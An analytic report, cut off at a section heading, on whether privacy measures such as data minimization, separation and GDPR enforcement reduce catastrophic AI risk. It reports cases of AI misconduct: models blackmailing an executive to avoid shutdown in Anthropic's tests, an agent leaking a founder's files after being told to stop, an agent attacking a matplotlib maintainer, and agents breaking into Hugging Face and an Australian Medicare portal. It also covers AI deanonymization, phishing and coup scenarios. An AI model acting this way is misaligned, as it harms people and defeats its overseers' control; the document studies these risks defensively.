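# Privacy advocacy and the reduction of catastrophic AI risk: shared goals, conflicts and coalitions

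## What do privacy advocates want, and what do people who fear an AI catastrophe want?

Privacy advocacy is organised work to limit what companies and governments can learn about people and what they can do with that information. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as electricity or food supply, or a permanent loss of human control. Privacy campaigners and researchers on catastrophic risk mostly work apart, but some in both groups worry about the same kind of AI system, one that holds private data, reads sensor feeds and can operate infrastructure. A privacy campaigner would object to such a system even if it worked perfectly, while someone who fears a catastrophe worries that it might not work as intended and that nobody could switch it off.

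### Data protection, surveillance and encryption

"Privacy" covers several aims, and a policy can serve one without serving the others. Data protection, the aim most closely tied to law, is a body of rules for organisations that handle personal data. One of these rules, data minimization, allows an organisation to collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a recruitment agency that sends every applicant the same questionnaire, including health questions that are relevant only to certain manual jobs. Asking those questions of someone who wants an office job is excessive.

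Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance that the regulator updated in March 2026, gives the example of a family doctor who passes the patient list to a spouse's travel agency so that it can offer holiday deals to patients who need to recuperate. The doctor has good reason to hold the list, but the agency does not.

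Both rules depend on the stated purpose, which the organisation writes itself. If the purpose is broad enough, almost any data counts as necessary. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) deals with privacy settings for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software, accounts or devices as well as answering questions. It notes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, as in "improving services", and that routine click-to-consent boxes override the minimum anyway.

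Opponents of surveillance, by contrast, object to the watching itself, above all by the state. A government can watch people without breaking data protection rules. British law treats certain reuses of personal data as compatible with whatever purpose an organisation first had, and according to the ICO these include public security, the detection of crime and taxation. So a company with a lawful basis can give customer records to the police for an investigation and still satisfy purpose limitation, though an opponent of surveillance may think the handover wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Privacy & Surveillance*, a campaign page from the American media-policy group Free Press, likewise lists corporate violations of privacy and unwarranted government spying as separate issues.

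People who defend encryption rely more on mathematics than on regulators. Data protection rules govern what the holder of readable data may do with them, whereas end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The service that carries the message never holds it in readable form, so its good behaviour matters much less. The best-known version is the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use, as CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* notes. Defenders of encryption therefore fight proposals such as key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys so that a government can obtain them.

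The organisations on this side divide the work roughly along those lines:

- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) defends civil liberties online, in court and in legislatures.
- The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a Washington research and advocacy group that specialises in privacy law.
- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a general civil liberties organisation that sues over government surveillance, among much else.
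- noyb, short for "none of your business", is a Vienna group that brings complaints under European data protection law.
- Signal is the nonprofit behind the encrypted messenger of the same name.
- Fight for the Future runs online protest campaigns on digital rights, including campaigns against facial recognition.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

Only very large harms count as catastrophic in this debate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three extreme outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but have lost any realistic way to steer their own future. People often use "AI safety" to mean work on preventing such outcomes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents that usage and disputes it, arguing that the field should draw no sharp line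 between catastrophic and lesser harms. Many people in AI safety, then, work on problems unrelated to extinction.

People who fear an AI catastrophe tend to fear loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for governments, uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing definitions, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees instead. These are "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage that can be contained, though not easily) and "strict" loss of control (permanent, and at worst leading to human extinction).

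What this side wants is for people to keep the ability to stop what they have built. Its organisations differ on how:

- The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that published the 2023 one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
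- Encode began as a student-led group and lobbies for AI legislation.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest research groups in the field, and now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

### How one system could come to hold everything

The feared system, here called an integrating AI, is a single AI with combined access to private data, sensor feeds and infrastructure across many areas of life. It could arise without anyone planning it. The scenario has four steps, and different writers have described different parts of it.

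Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests advanced AI models, expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into settings that are now too complex or too costly for it. Each new setting gives the system access to more things and permission to do more. Products that do this on a small scale are already on sale. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, describes an assistant that arranges an event for its user. According to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, that one task requires access to the user's browser, card details, calendar and messages.

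Phones and computers normally keep data and access rights in separate stores, so that entry to one does not give entry to the rest. This is called compartmentalization. Whittaker points out in Computer Weekly that Signal, for example, cannot see the user's calendar. An agent that runs a whole errand removes this separation, because it needs what she calls in TechRadar "something that looks like root permission", meaning full administrative access to the device. End-to-end encryption is then little help, because the agent reads messages after the phone has decrypted them.

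A phone assistant is very different from a power grid, and Whittaker worries about security and private data, without making any claim about catastrophe. There is less source material on combined access at a larger scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent imagines the three largest private AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. This is one person's hypothetical, not a finding of the panel. The market is concentrated enough to make it conceivable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. That market share doesn't show that any of the three has pooled its customers' data, but it supports a narrower worry that a failure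 at one supplier would affect many firms at once.

In the third step, someone's aims go wrong, possibly the AI system's own. A system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, which can happen without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while its surroundings stayed the same. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction without misalignment could also cause a disaster once a system has enough access.

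An AI that does exactly what its controllers ask could also cause a catastrophe if they misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes political and military leaders who replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and heads of AI projects who build secret loyalties into their systems. This isn't strictly loss of control, since somebody remains in charge, but the result may look much the same to everyone else. Opponents of state surveillance will find this scenario the most familiar.

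The last step is that no separate body can stop it. The forum summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Replacing them with machines removes that check. The check may also fail, less visibly, when nobody is plotting to seize power. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI security in critical infrastructure, warns that operators may have formal authority over a system that acts faster than they can respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts it as accidental loss of control when a society depends so heavily on AI that it can no longer collectively decide to shut the systems off. A ruler who gathers all the controls in one place isn't safe either, because several parties can lose control at the same time, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes.

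Listing the steps in sequence makes them sound more inevitable than they are. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every transition in such a chain needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not carry over to the next. Handing decisions to machines is not a catastrophe as long as people keep the right to decide otherwise, a replacement for the machine, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. If a step is essential, reformers can make that route less likely by blocking it, though other routes would stay open. Restricting data and keeping it separate might block the step in which access is combined.

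### How good is the evidence?

Experts disagree widely about loss of control over AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report's own assessment is that current systems show early signs of these abilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

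The most systematic check on those early signs is a review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. It covers 19 empirical studies and eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for an AI to escape control. For each pairing of study and property, three of its authors independently judged whether the test measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The review rated six properties "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralization (the coin problem), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training or tests award points), self-preservation and strategic deception. It rated autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep the copies running, "speculative" because the two available studies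 conflict. It rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

These labels grade the evidence for a risk, not its probability. "Weakly plausible" means that low-quality evidence points towards the risk. A stricter grader would leave only strategic deception at "weakly plausible", while a more generous one would raise both deception and agency to "highly plausible".

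The result on situational awareness seems to conflict with the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Much of the difference probably comes from how situational awareness is defined. The report counts only observable behaviour, so it includes recognition whatever the cause. Uuk and colleagues ask whether the model has real knowledge of itself or merely remembers public test questions from its training data, and the studies with positive findings don't settle that.

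Three of the review's six authors, the same three who graded the studies, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to this argument, though a campaigner would hardly want a verdict of "weakly plausible". The review's age is a bigger limitation. The search for studies ended in August 2025, and the authors place the tested models a generation behind the frontier, so they offer the result as a baseline for monitoring and expect it to shift. They also left out cases in which people hand over authority bit by bit, and concentrated on systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. That is a large omission for the integrating AI. The review covers one branch of the third step, where the system's own aims go wrong, and barely addresses rulers who misuse an obedient machine or a public that can no longer do without one. The authors ask for sustained analysis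 of the risk, without dismissing it or taking resources from dangers that have better evidence behind them.

### Three claims to test

The hopeful claim is that privacy work reduces catastrophic risk, because an AI can do less damage if it cannot access data or combine it. Stix and colleagues, who never mention privacy, give this some support. They recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which is close to data minimization.

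A sceptic would say that privacy work does not reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The dangerous abilities may not depend on personal data, and privacy rules will not constrain a system that has already escaped control.

The third claim is that privacy work increases the risk of an AI catastrophe, because some safety measures depend on seeing how AI is used. In usage monitoring, for example, an AI provider inspects prompts, outputs and agent actions to find misuse or dangerous behaviour, and strong privacy protection can prevent this. All three claims could be true of different measures, since a rule against reusing patient lists and a chatbot whose provider cannot read its conversations may not change the risk in the same direction.

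## How would less data, kept apart, limit an AI that escapes control?

An AI agent that handles complaints for an electricity company needs the customer's account and the record of recent power cuts. For convenience, the company might also let it read staff email, personnel files and the engineers' shared folders. If the agent's aims then go wrong, it can find out who works nights in the control room, which of them has money troubles and what software they use. The email may also contain a password that one engineer sent to another, which the agent could use to open the control software and cut off power to a whole district.

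The hope that privacy work could limit an AI that escapes control depends on a chain of steps. Data gives the AI knowledge of people and machines, that knowledge combined with passwords and other credentials gives it access, and access lets it act. Data minimization, deletion and separation interfere with different steps, and some of these measures are more reliable than others.

### From data to action

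Minimization and deletion mainly limit what an AI knows. If the company never gives the agent the personnel files, the agent can't look up who is in debt. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*, a survey of the technical methods, that how much this removes depends on how the company does it. Their running example is a hospital that collects patient records to predict disease and has a cloud company do the computing. The hospital can collect records from fewer patients, but that doesn't protect the patients whose records it still collects. It can also hold less about each patient, for instance by dropping a field or storing an age range instead of an age.

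If the AI may be untrustworthy, it matters more where data is minimized. The survey lists six points at which an intruder could get at the data or at what a model has learned from it. If a patient's device removes a field before sending anything, no later party holds that field. Protection that the cloud company adds at the end assumes that every earlier party is trustworthy, which is the wrong assumption if the AI collects the data. Deleting a database after training a model on it may not get rid of everything, because an intruder who obtains the model can try to extract records from it.

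Separation mainly limits what an agent can access. The agent can't use a password kept in a store it can't open. But an agent that knows enough about the staff could try to trick one of them into giving it the password. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents built profiles of their targets from public information and used them to write phishing emails. The profiles were comprehensive for 88% of the targets, and people clicked on the emails about as often as on those written by human experts. Minimization should therefore also limit access a little, since a thinner profile presumably makes a less convincing email.

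For the last link, Stix and colleagues propose limits on three things. An AI system's "deployment context" is its intended use and the environment it works in. Its "affordances" are the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Its "permissions" are what it has authority to do with them. For example, a system may be able to read a social media site, which is an affordance, but have no permission to post there. The electricity company could leave its agent unconnected to the control software, or let it read fault reports but issue no commands. Stix and colleagues advise removing whatever the task doesn't need and working through every action that each remaining affordance would make possible. They would reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

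Privacy law barely covers this last link. European law defines personal data broadly enough to include IP addresses and cookies, but a command that opens a circuit breaker isn't information about anybody. The company could hold only the customer data it needs and still connect its agent to the control room. It would have to limit the agent's powers even though no data protection rule would require it to.

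### Ten databases, joined and apart

A made-up example shows how separation changes the odds. An organisation has ten databases, and an intruder (human or AI) has a 10% chance of breaking into each one, independently of the others. Suppose the organisation merges them into a single store, as a government does when it combines its records, and that store also has a 10% chance of being breached. The intruder then has a 10% chance of getting everything, and the organisation loses one database's worth of data on average.

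If the organisation keeps the ten apart, each with a separate 10% risk, it still loses one on average. But the chance of losing all ten is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, and the chance of losing five or more is about one in 600.

However, separation raises the chance of losing at least one database from 10% for the joined store to 65% (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power). If losing any one of the ten would be enough for a catastrophe, separation makes things worse. It helps when the harm comes from combining databases. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of databases lost, because an intruder with several sets of records on the same people can match them against each other. The expected harm is then 10 units for the joined store and 1.9 for the separate ones, although the average number of databases lost is the same. The worry about the integrating AI is that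 it would combine data, so separation helps in that case.

The assumption that the databases fail independently is doubtful. All ten may run on the same cloud service or share an administrator password. If there is also a 2% chance of a shared flaw that opens everything, the chance of total loss rises to about 2%. Keeping the databases separate then lowers that chance by a factor of about six, rather than a billion. An AI agent that can log in to all ten systems is a shared flaw of this kind, and so is an AI feature that reads everything on a device.

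A more capable intruder, with a 90% chance of breaking into each database, would get into all ten about 35% of the time, even if the organisation kept them apart and they shared no flaw.

| Chance of a breach | Average number lost | All ten lost if joined | All ten lost if apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% each, plus a 2% shared flaw | about 1.2 | about 12% | about 2% |
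| 90% each, independent | 9 | 90% | about 35% |

So keeping databases separate reduces the worst-case loss far more than the average loss, and it protects less when the databases share flaws or the attacker is more capable. But an organisation that deletes five of its ten databases halves its average loss however capable the intruder is. Deletion is therefore the better protection against a very capable AI, for any data the organisation can do without.

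### Private facts as leverage

The best-known evidence that an AI might use private facts against someone comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they could learn that the person planning to shut them down was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

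A model that had never seen the emails about the affair could not have threatened to reveal it. This is about as clear a case for minimization as possible, partly because the researchers built the scenario around a secret and left it where the model would find it. In a more extreme version, they gave the models the chance to kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. A model needs only the ability to cancel alerts to do that, so withholding personal data would not have protected him.

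Anthropic has since trained the behaviour out of its models, at least on this test. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When given tools, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

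Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misconduct by training a model on thousands of examples of an assistant behaving well in situations much like the tests. The average rate over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. Yet training on near-copies of a test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. A perfect score on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Withholding a secret from a model works however the model was trained, but only if someone thinks to do it.

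Withholding data can also remove a safeguard. In a simulation described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the founder of a failed startup asks an agent running on GPT-5.5 to send investors a final notice of what they will get back. The agent can read the files on his laptop. In one run, it finds records of a $35,000 payment to the founder that he wants kept from the investors. It passes details from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and, after he tells it to stop, warns the investors as well. If the founder had given it only the investor list and the text of the notice, it could not have leaked those details, but it also could not have noticed the fraud. Access to the evidence did not guarantee good conduct, since in another run the same model helped him hide the payment. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures like these,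 so the runs show what an agent can do with a laptop's contents, but not how often it would do it.

They also mention an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used open-source software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personalized attack on him to make him change his mind. Open-source maintainers do much of their work in public, so stricter handling of private data might have done little to protect him.

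### Identifying people from what they write

Dropping a field from a record doesn't help much if a model can infer the missing fact from the rest. In earlier studies summarised by Lermen and colleagues, language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy, and 85–92% of the personal attributes extracted by AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents, were correct.

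Their own experiments tested the next step, putting a name to the profile. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search who each person was. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. However, these users were not hiding who they were, and Lermen and colleagues say that their profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones.

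A harder trial used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before release. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists it was tested on, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and can't be sure of all of them.

An AI that can read two databases may be able to match their records even if they share no names or account numbers. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users, the researchers' system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Keeping two databases separate therefore requires preventing an AI that can read one from opening the other.

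The evidence for minimization is better. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of Reddit users who discuss films into two profiles each and tried to match the halves. With 90% of its proposed matches correct, the system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. These groups contain different people, and those who post a lot may be recognisable in other ways too, but the difference is large and in the direction we would expect if minimization works. Redaction may also help. The paper cites a study of anonymized court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify the people involved.

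A name is useful to an escaped AI if it leads to someone with access. Lermen and colleagues suggest that hostile groups could identify important employees and build rapport with them online, to exploit later. An AI looking for the engineer with the control-room password could do the same.

### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

An AI system might also talk someone into helping it. The largest experiments suggest that personal data makes an AI's arguments only slightly more persuasive, so data minimization would weaken them only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some versions of the models received the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization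 moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

A smaller experiment found that tailoring could even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an invented city should adopt the budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. For some participants it explained the arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis. The version with neither persuaded people most, though in every version, most of those who had first approved the budget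 rejected it after the conversation. But the tailored assistant announced its tailoring with a line about the participant's background, and a subtler one might persuade more people.

The results are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a personalized GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did, and a set of political experiments in which personalization looked like the best strategy until the researchers added a comparison group without personalization.

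The latest work suggests that AI persuades through the number of claims it makes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A model can produce 37 claims about a policy without any data about its reader.

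The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That decline matters in an election, but an AI trying to get a password needs to persuade one person for only about a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that logins and identity checks still limit whom an AI can reach. For the electricity company, keeping the agent away from the engineers' contact details and chat channels may therefore do more good than hiding their hobbies from it. The case for withholding secrets still holds, because these experiments used opinions, demographics and pastimes, which an AI could rarely use to threaten anyone.

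### Where the argument is weakest

Some of the most feared abilities hardly depend on personal data. A model that helps someone design a pathogen draws on textbooks, scientific papers and laboratory methods, and patient lists would add little. A model that looks for flaws in software needs the software. Data minimization in the legal sense does almost nothing to limit either ability. Hacking is a partial exception, because many attacks target people. Lermen and colleagues cite an argument by Carlini and colleagues that language models make it affordable to tailor an attack to each individual user, and this tailoring uses personal data. An AI that needed human helpers in a laboratory might also use private facts to recruit or coerce them, but that is conjecture.

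A capable system could also steal data it wasn't given. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation group METR. Stix and colleagues propose limiting an AI's affordances and permissions, which they expect to reduce the risk now and in the near future. They concede that later systems may find ways around the limits or persuade people to lift them, and that the limits make an AI less useful.

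An AI that escapes control belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the intruder succeeds nine times in ten. Keeping data in separate stores delays such an AI, because each extra store requires another break-in and gives someone another chance to notice. The delay helps only if people are watching and can still shut the system off. Deletion protects better, since even a very capable system can't steal a record that no longer exists, though it may be able to infer the contents from other information.

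A strict rule on new collection would not remove data that already exists, such as years of old posts, and age alone doesn't make that data harmless. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, with a year's gap between them, and put the later profiles in a pool of 10,000. Their best method matched the two profiles for about a third of the users, with 99% of its answers correct.

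Credentials and live feeds are easier to take back. The electricity company can change a leaked password the same day, and a camera feed is of little use to an AI once the company cuts off its access. The objection about existing data therefore applies mostly to the first link in the chain, knowledge of people, and much less to access. Platforms could also make old posts harder to gather. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting automated access to user data and restricting bulk exports. They are less hopeful that AI providers could block the matching itself, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking.

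## What has data protection law stopped or delayed in AI?

An electricity company can choose to keep personnel files away from its complaints agent, and in the European Union a regulator can force it to. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, every member state has a data protection authority that can order a company to stop using personal data. AI companies use a lot of personal data to train and run their models, so these authorities can act against a chatbot without waiting for a law on AI. It is less clear that their orders have made any AI system less dangerous.

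### What a European regulator can order

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. Consent is one, but a developer that trains on text from the internet can hardly get it from everyone whose posts it uses, so it is likely to rely on "legitimate interest" instead. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that the company must then define an interest that is lawful, real and precisely stated. It must also show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned do not override it. The company bears the burden of proof on every part of this test.

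The electricity company has a real interest in handling complaints quickly. But its agent can do that without knowing which engineers are in debt, so the company would fail the necessity test, and the regulator would not have to weigh the company's interest against anyone's rights.

Training a large model is a harder case. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities, accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, but said regulators must judge each case separately.

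If a company fails the test, the authority can restrict or ban the processing, order the company to erase data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Board's opinion also lists erasing the model itself as a possible measure if the developer trained it on data it had no right to use. Erasing the model would matter most for catastrophic risk, because it would remove a capable system altogether. But this power depends on how the developer got the training data, not on how dangerous the model is, so the regulator couldn't use it against a dangerous model trained on lawful data.

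The GDPR also requires an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and Ireland's has dealt with Meta and X over training on users' posts. The Irish regulator matters because most American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. A national block can keep a chatbot from the public in one country, but the developer can still train a stronger model elsewhere. A developer barred from using one group's posts can also still train on the rest of the internet.

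### What OpenAI changed in Canada

Canadian regulators have similar concerns, and their investigation of OpenAI shows fairly fully what a company does when they find against it. The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, worked with his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. He announced the outcome on 6 May 2026 in his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*. The investigation began in 2023, and OpenAI released several generations of models during it.

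According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, the commissioners found that OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information without adequate safeguards or consent, and that users had no way to see, correct or delete what it held about them. By then the company had retired the models that broke the rules and begun using a filter to mask details such as names and phone numbers in its training data. It promised a new notice within three months for people who use ChatGPT without signing in. Within six months it was to make its data export tools easier to use and confirm that nobody could use retired datasets for active development. It was also to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives.

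The filter comes closest to the kind of data minimization that might limit an AI that escapes control. However, experiments by Lermen and colleagues showed that an agent with web search can look up what its model never learned.

Retiring the models was less drastic than it sounds, because AI companies routinely replace old models with more capable ones, and these were already retired when the commissioners announced their findings. Nothing on the list limits which tools an agent may use or which systems it may access.

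### The proposed European rule for AI

While Canada was finishing its investigation, European governments were working on a change that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The change is part of the "Digital Omnibus", which the European Commission presented in November 2025. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains that the package has two parts. One would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation. The other postpones duties under the EU's AI Act, including those for high-risk systems, and entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review.

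The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate an AI system. European Law Blog traces the article through negotiations between member states' governments in the Council of the EU. The Cypriot presidency kept it in February 2026, but in May moved it to a recital, an explanatory passage that is not a rule. The Irish presidency restored it as Article 88bis in September. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament has not yet adopted one, and companies' existing duties stay the same until the two agree on a law.

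The Vienna privacy group noyb, which opposes the article, reads it as a presumption that an AI company's interest overrides people's rights. Its chairman, Max Schrems, complains in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that something illegal to do in a spreadsheet would become legal if an AI agent did it. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, an Italian account of the Council document, is less alarming. It reports that the text specifies that developing or operating an AI system is not a legitimate interest by itself, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data, what alternatives it considered and how it assessed the effects on people.

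If that clause survives, noyb's reading is too strong. European Law Blog's objection is more modest and harder to answer. The three-part test would keep its wording, but the legislature would already have decided part of what each company now has to prove. A regulator who doubts that a company has a legitimate interest would have to contend with a statute that mentions AI by name. The Council also replaced the unconditional right to object to data use that the Commission had proposed with a reference to the ordinary right, which is weaker.

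Most of the public argument is about training AI, including on posts and chats that people wrote years ago. The provision on *operating* AI matters more for catastrophic risk. It could cover an agent that reads staff email and customer accounts as it works, which is how an integrating AI would get its data. Purpose limitation currently restricts such access. The Paypers reports the complaint that Article 88bis would instead approve a technology regardless of its purpose.

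A less noticed proposal from the member states may have a larger effect. It would narrow the definition of personal data so that, according to The Paypers, user IDs, IP addresses and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Organisations use these identifiers to match records across databases. If the GDPR no longer covered them, it would do much less to limit this matching, just as AI makes it easier. The Paypers relies heavily on noyb for its account, though, and Parliament may not accept the change.

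Support for the proposals does not follow the usual political lines. Germany and other member states backed the Council's text, and most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members want to keep the present law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals too. Schrems has said that he might challenge an adopted law at the EU's Court of Justice. The provisions on AI operation and identifiers affect how much personal data one AI system could combine, but no AI safety group appears to have joined noyb's campaign. Their absence would make sense if they see the GDPR as a law about advertising and training data.

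### How an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent got into an Australian government computer system without permission, and data protection law barely covered the incident. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

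The portal had a public page for requesting reports. OpenAI later told the agency by email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through that page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
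| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The sources give slightly different dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* places the access on 18 June and the discovery on 11 August, probably because of the time difference with the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July for the access, which looks like a mistake because the released documents and the other reports all place it in June.

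This was a "deviation", the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed for loss of control. Albanese later called the incident's privacy impact minor. The slow detection and reporting are more worrying. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover what its own agent had done, and only through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

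OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

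### Was it a privacy breach?

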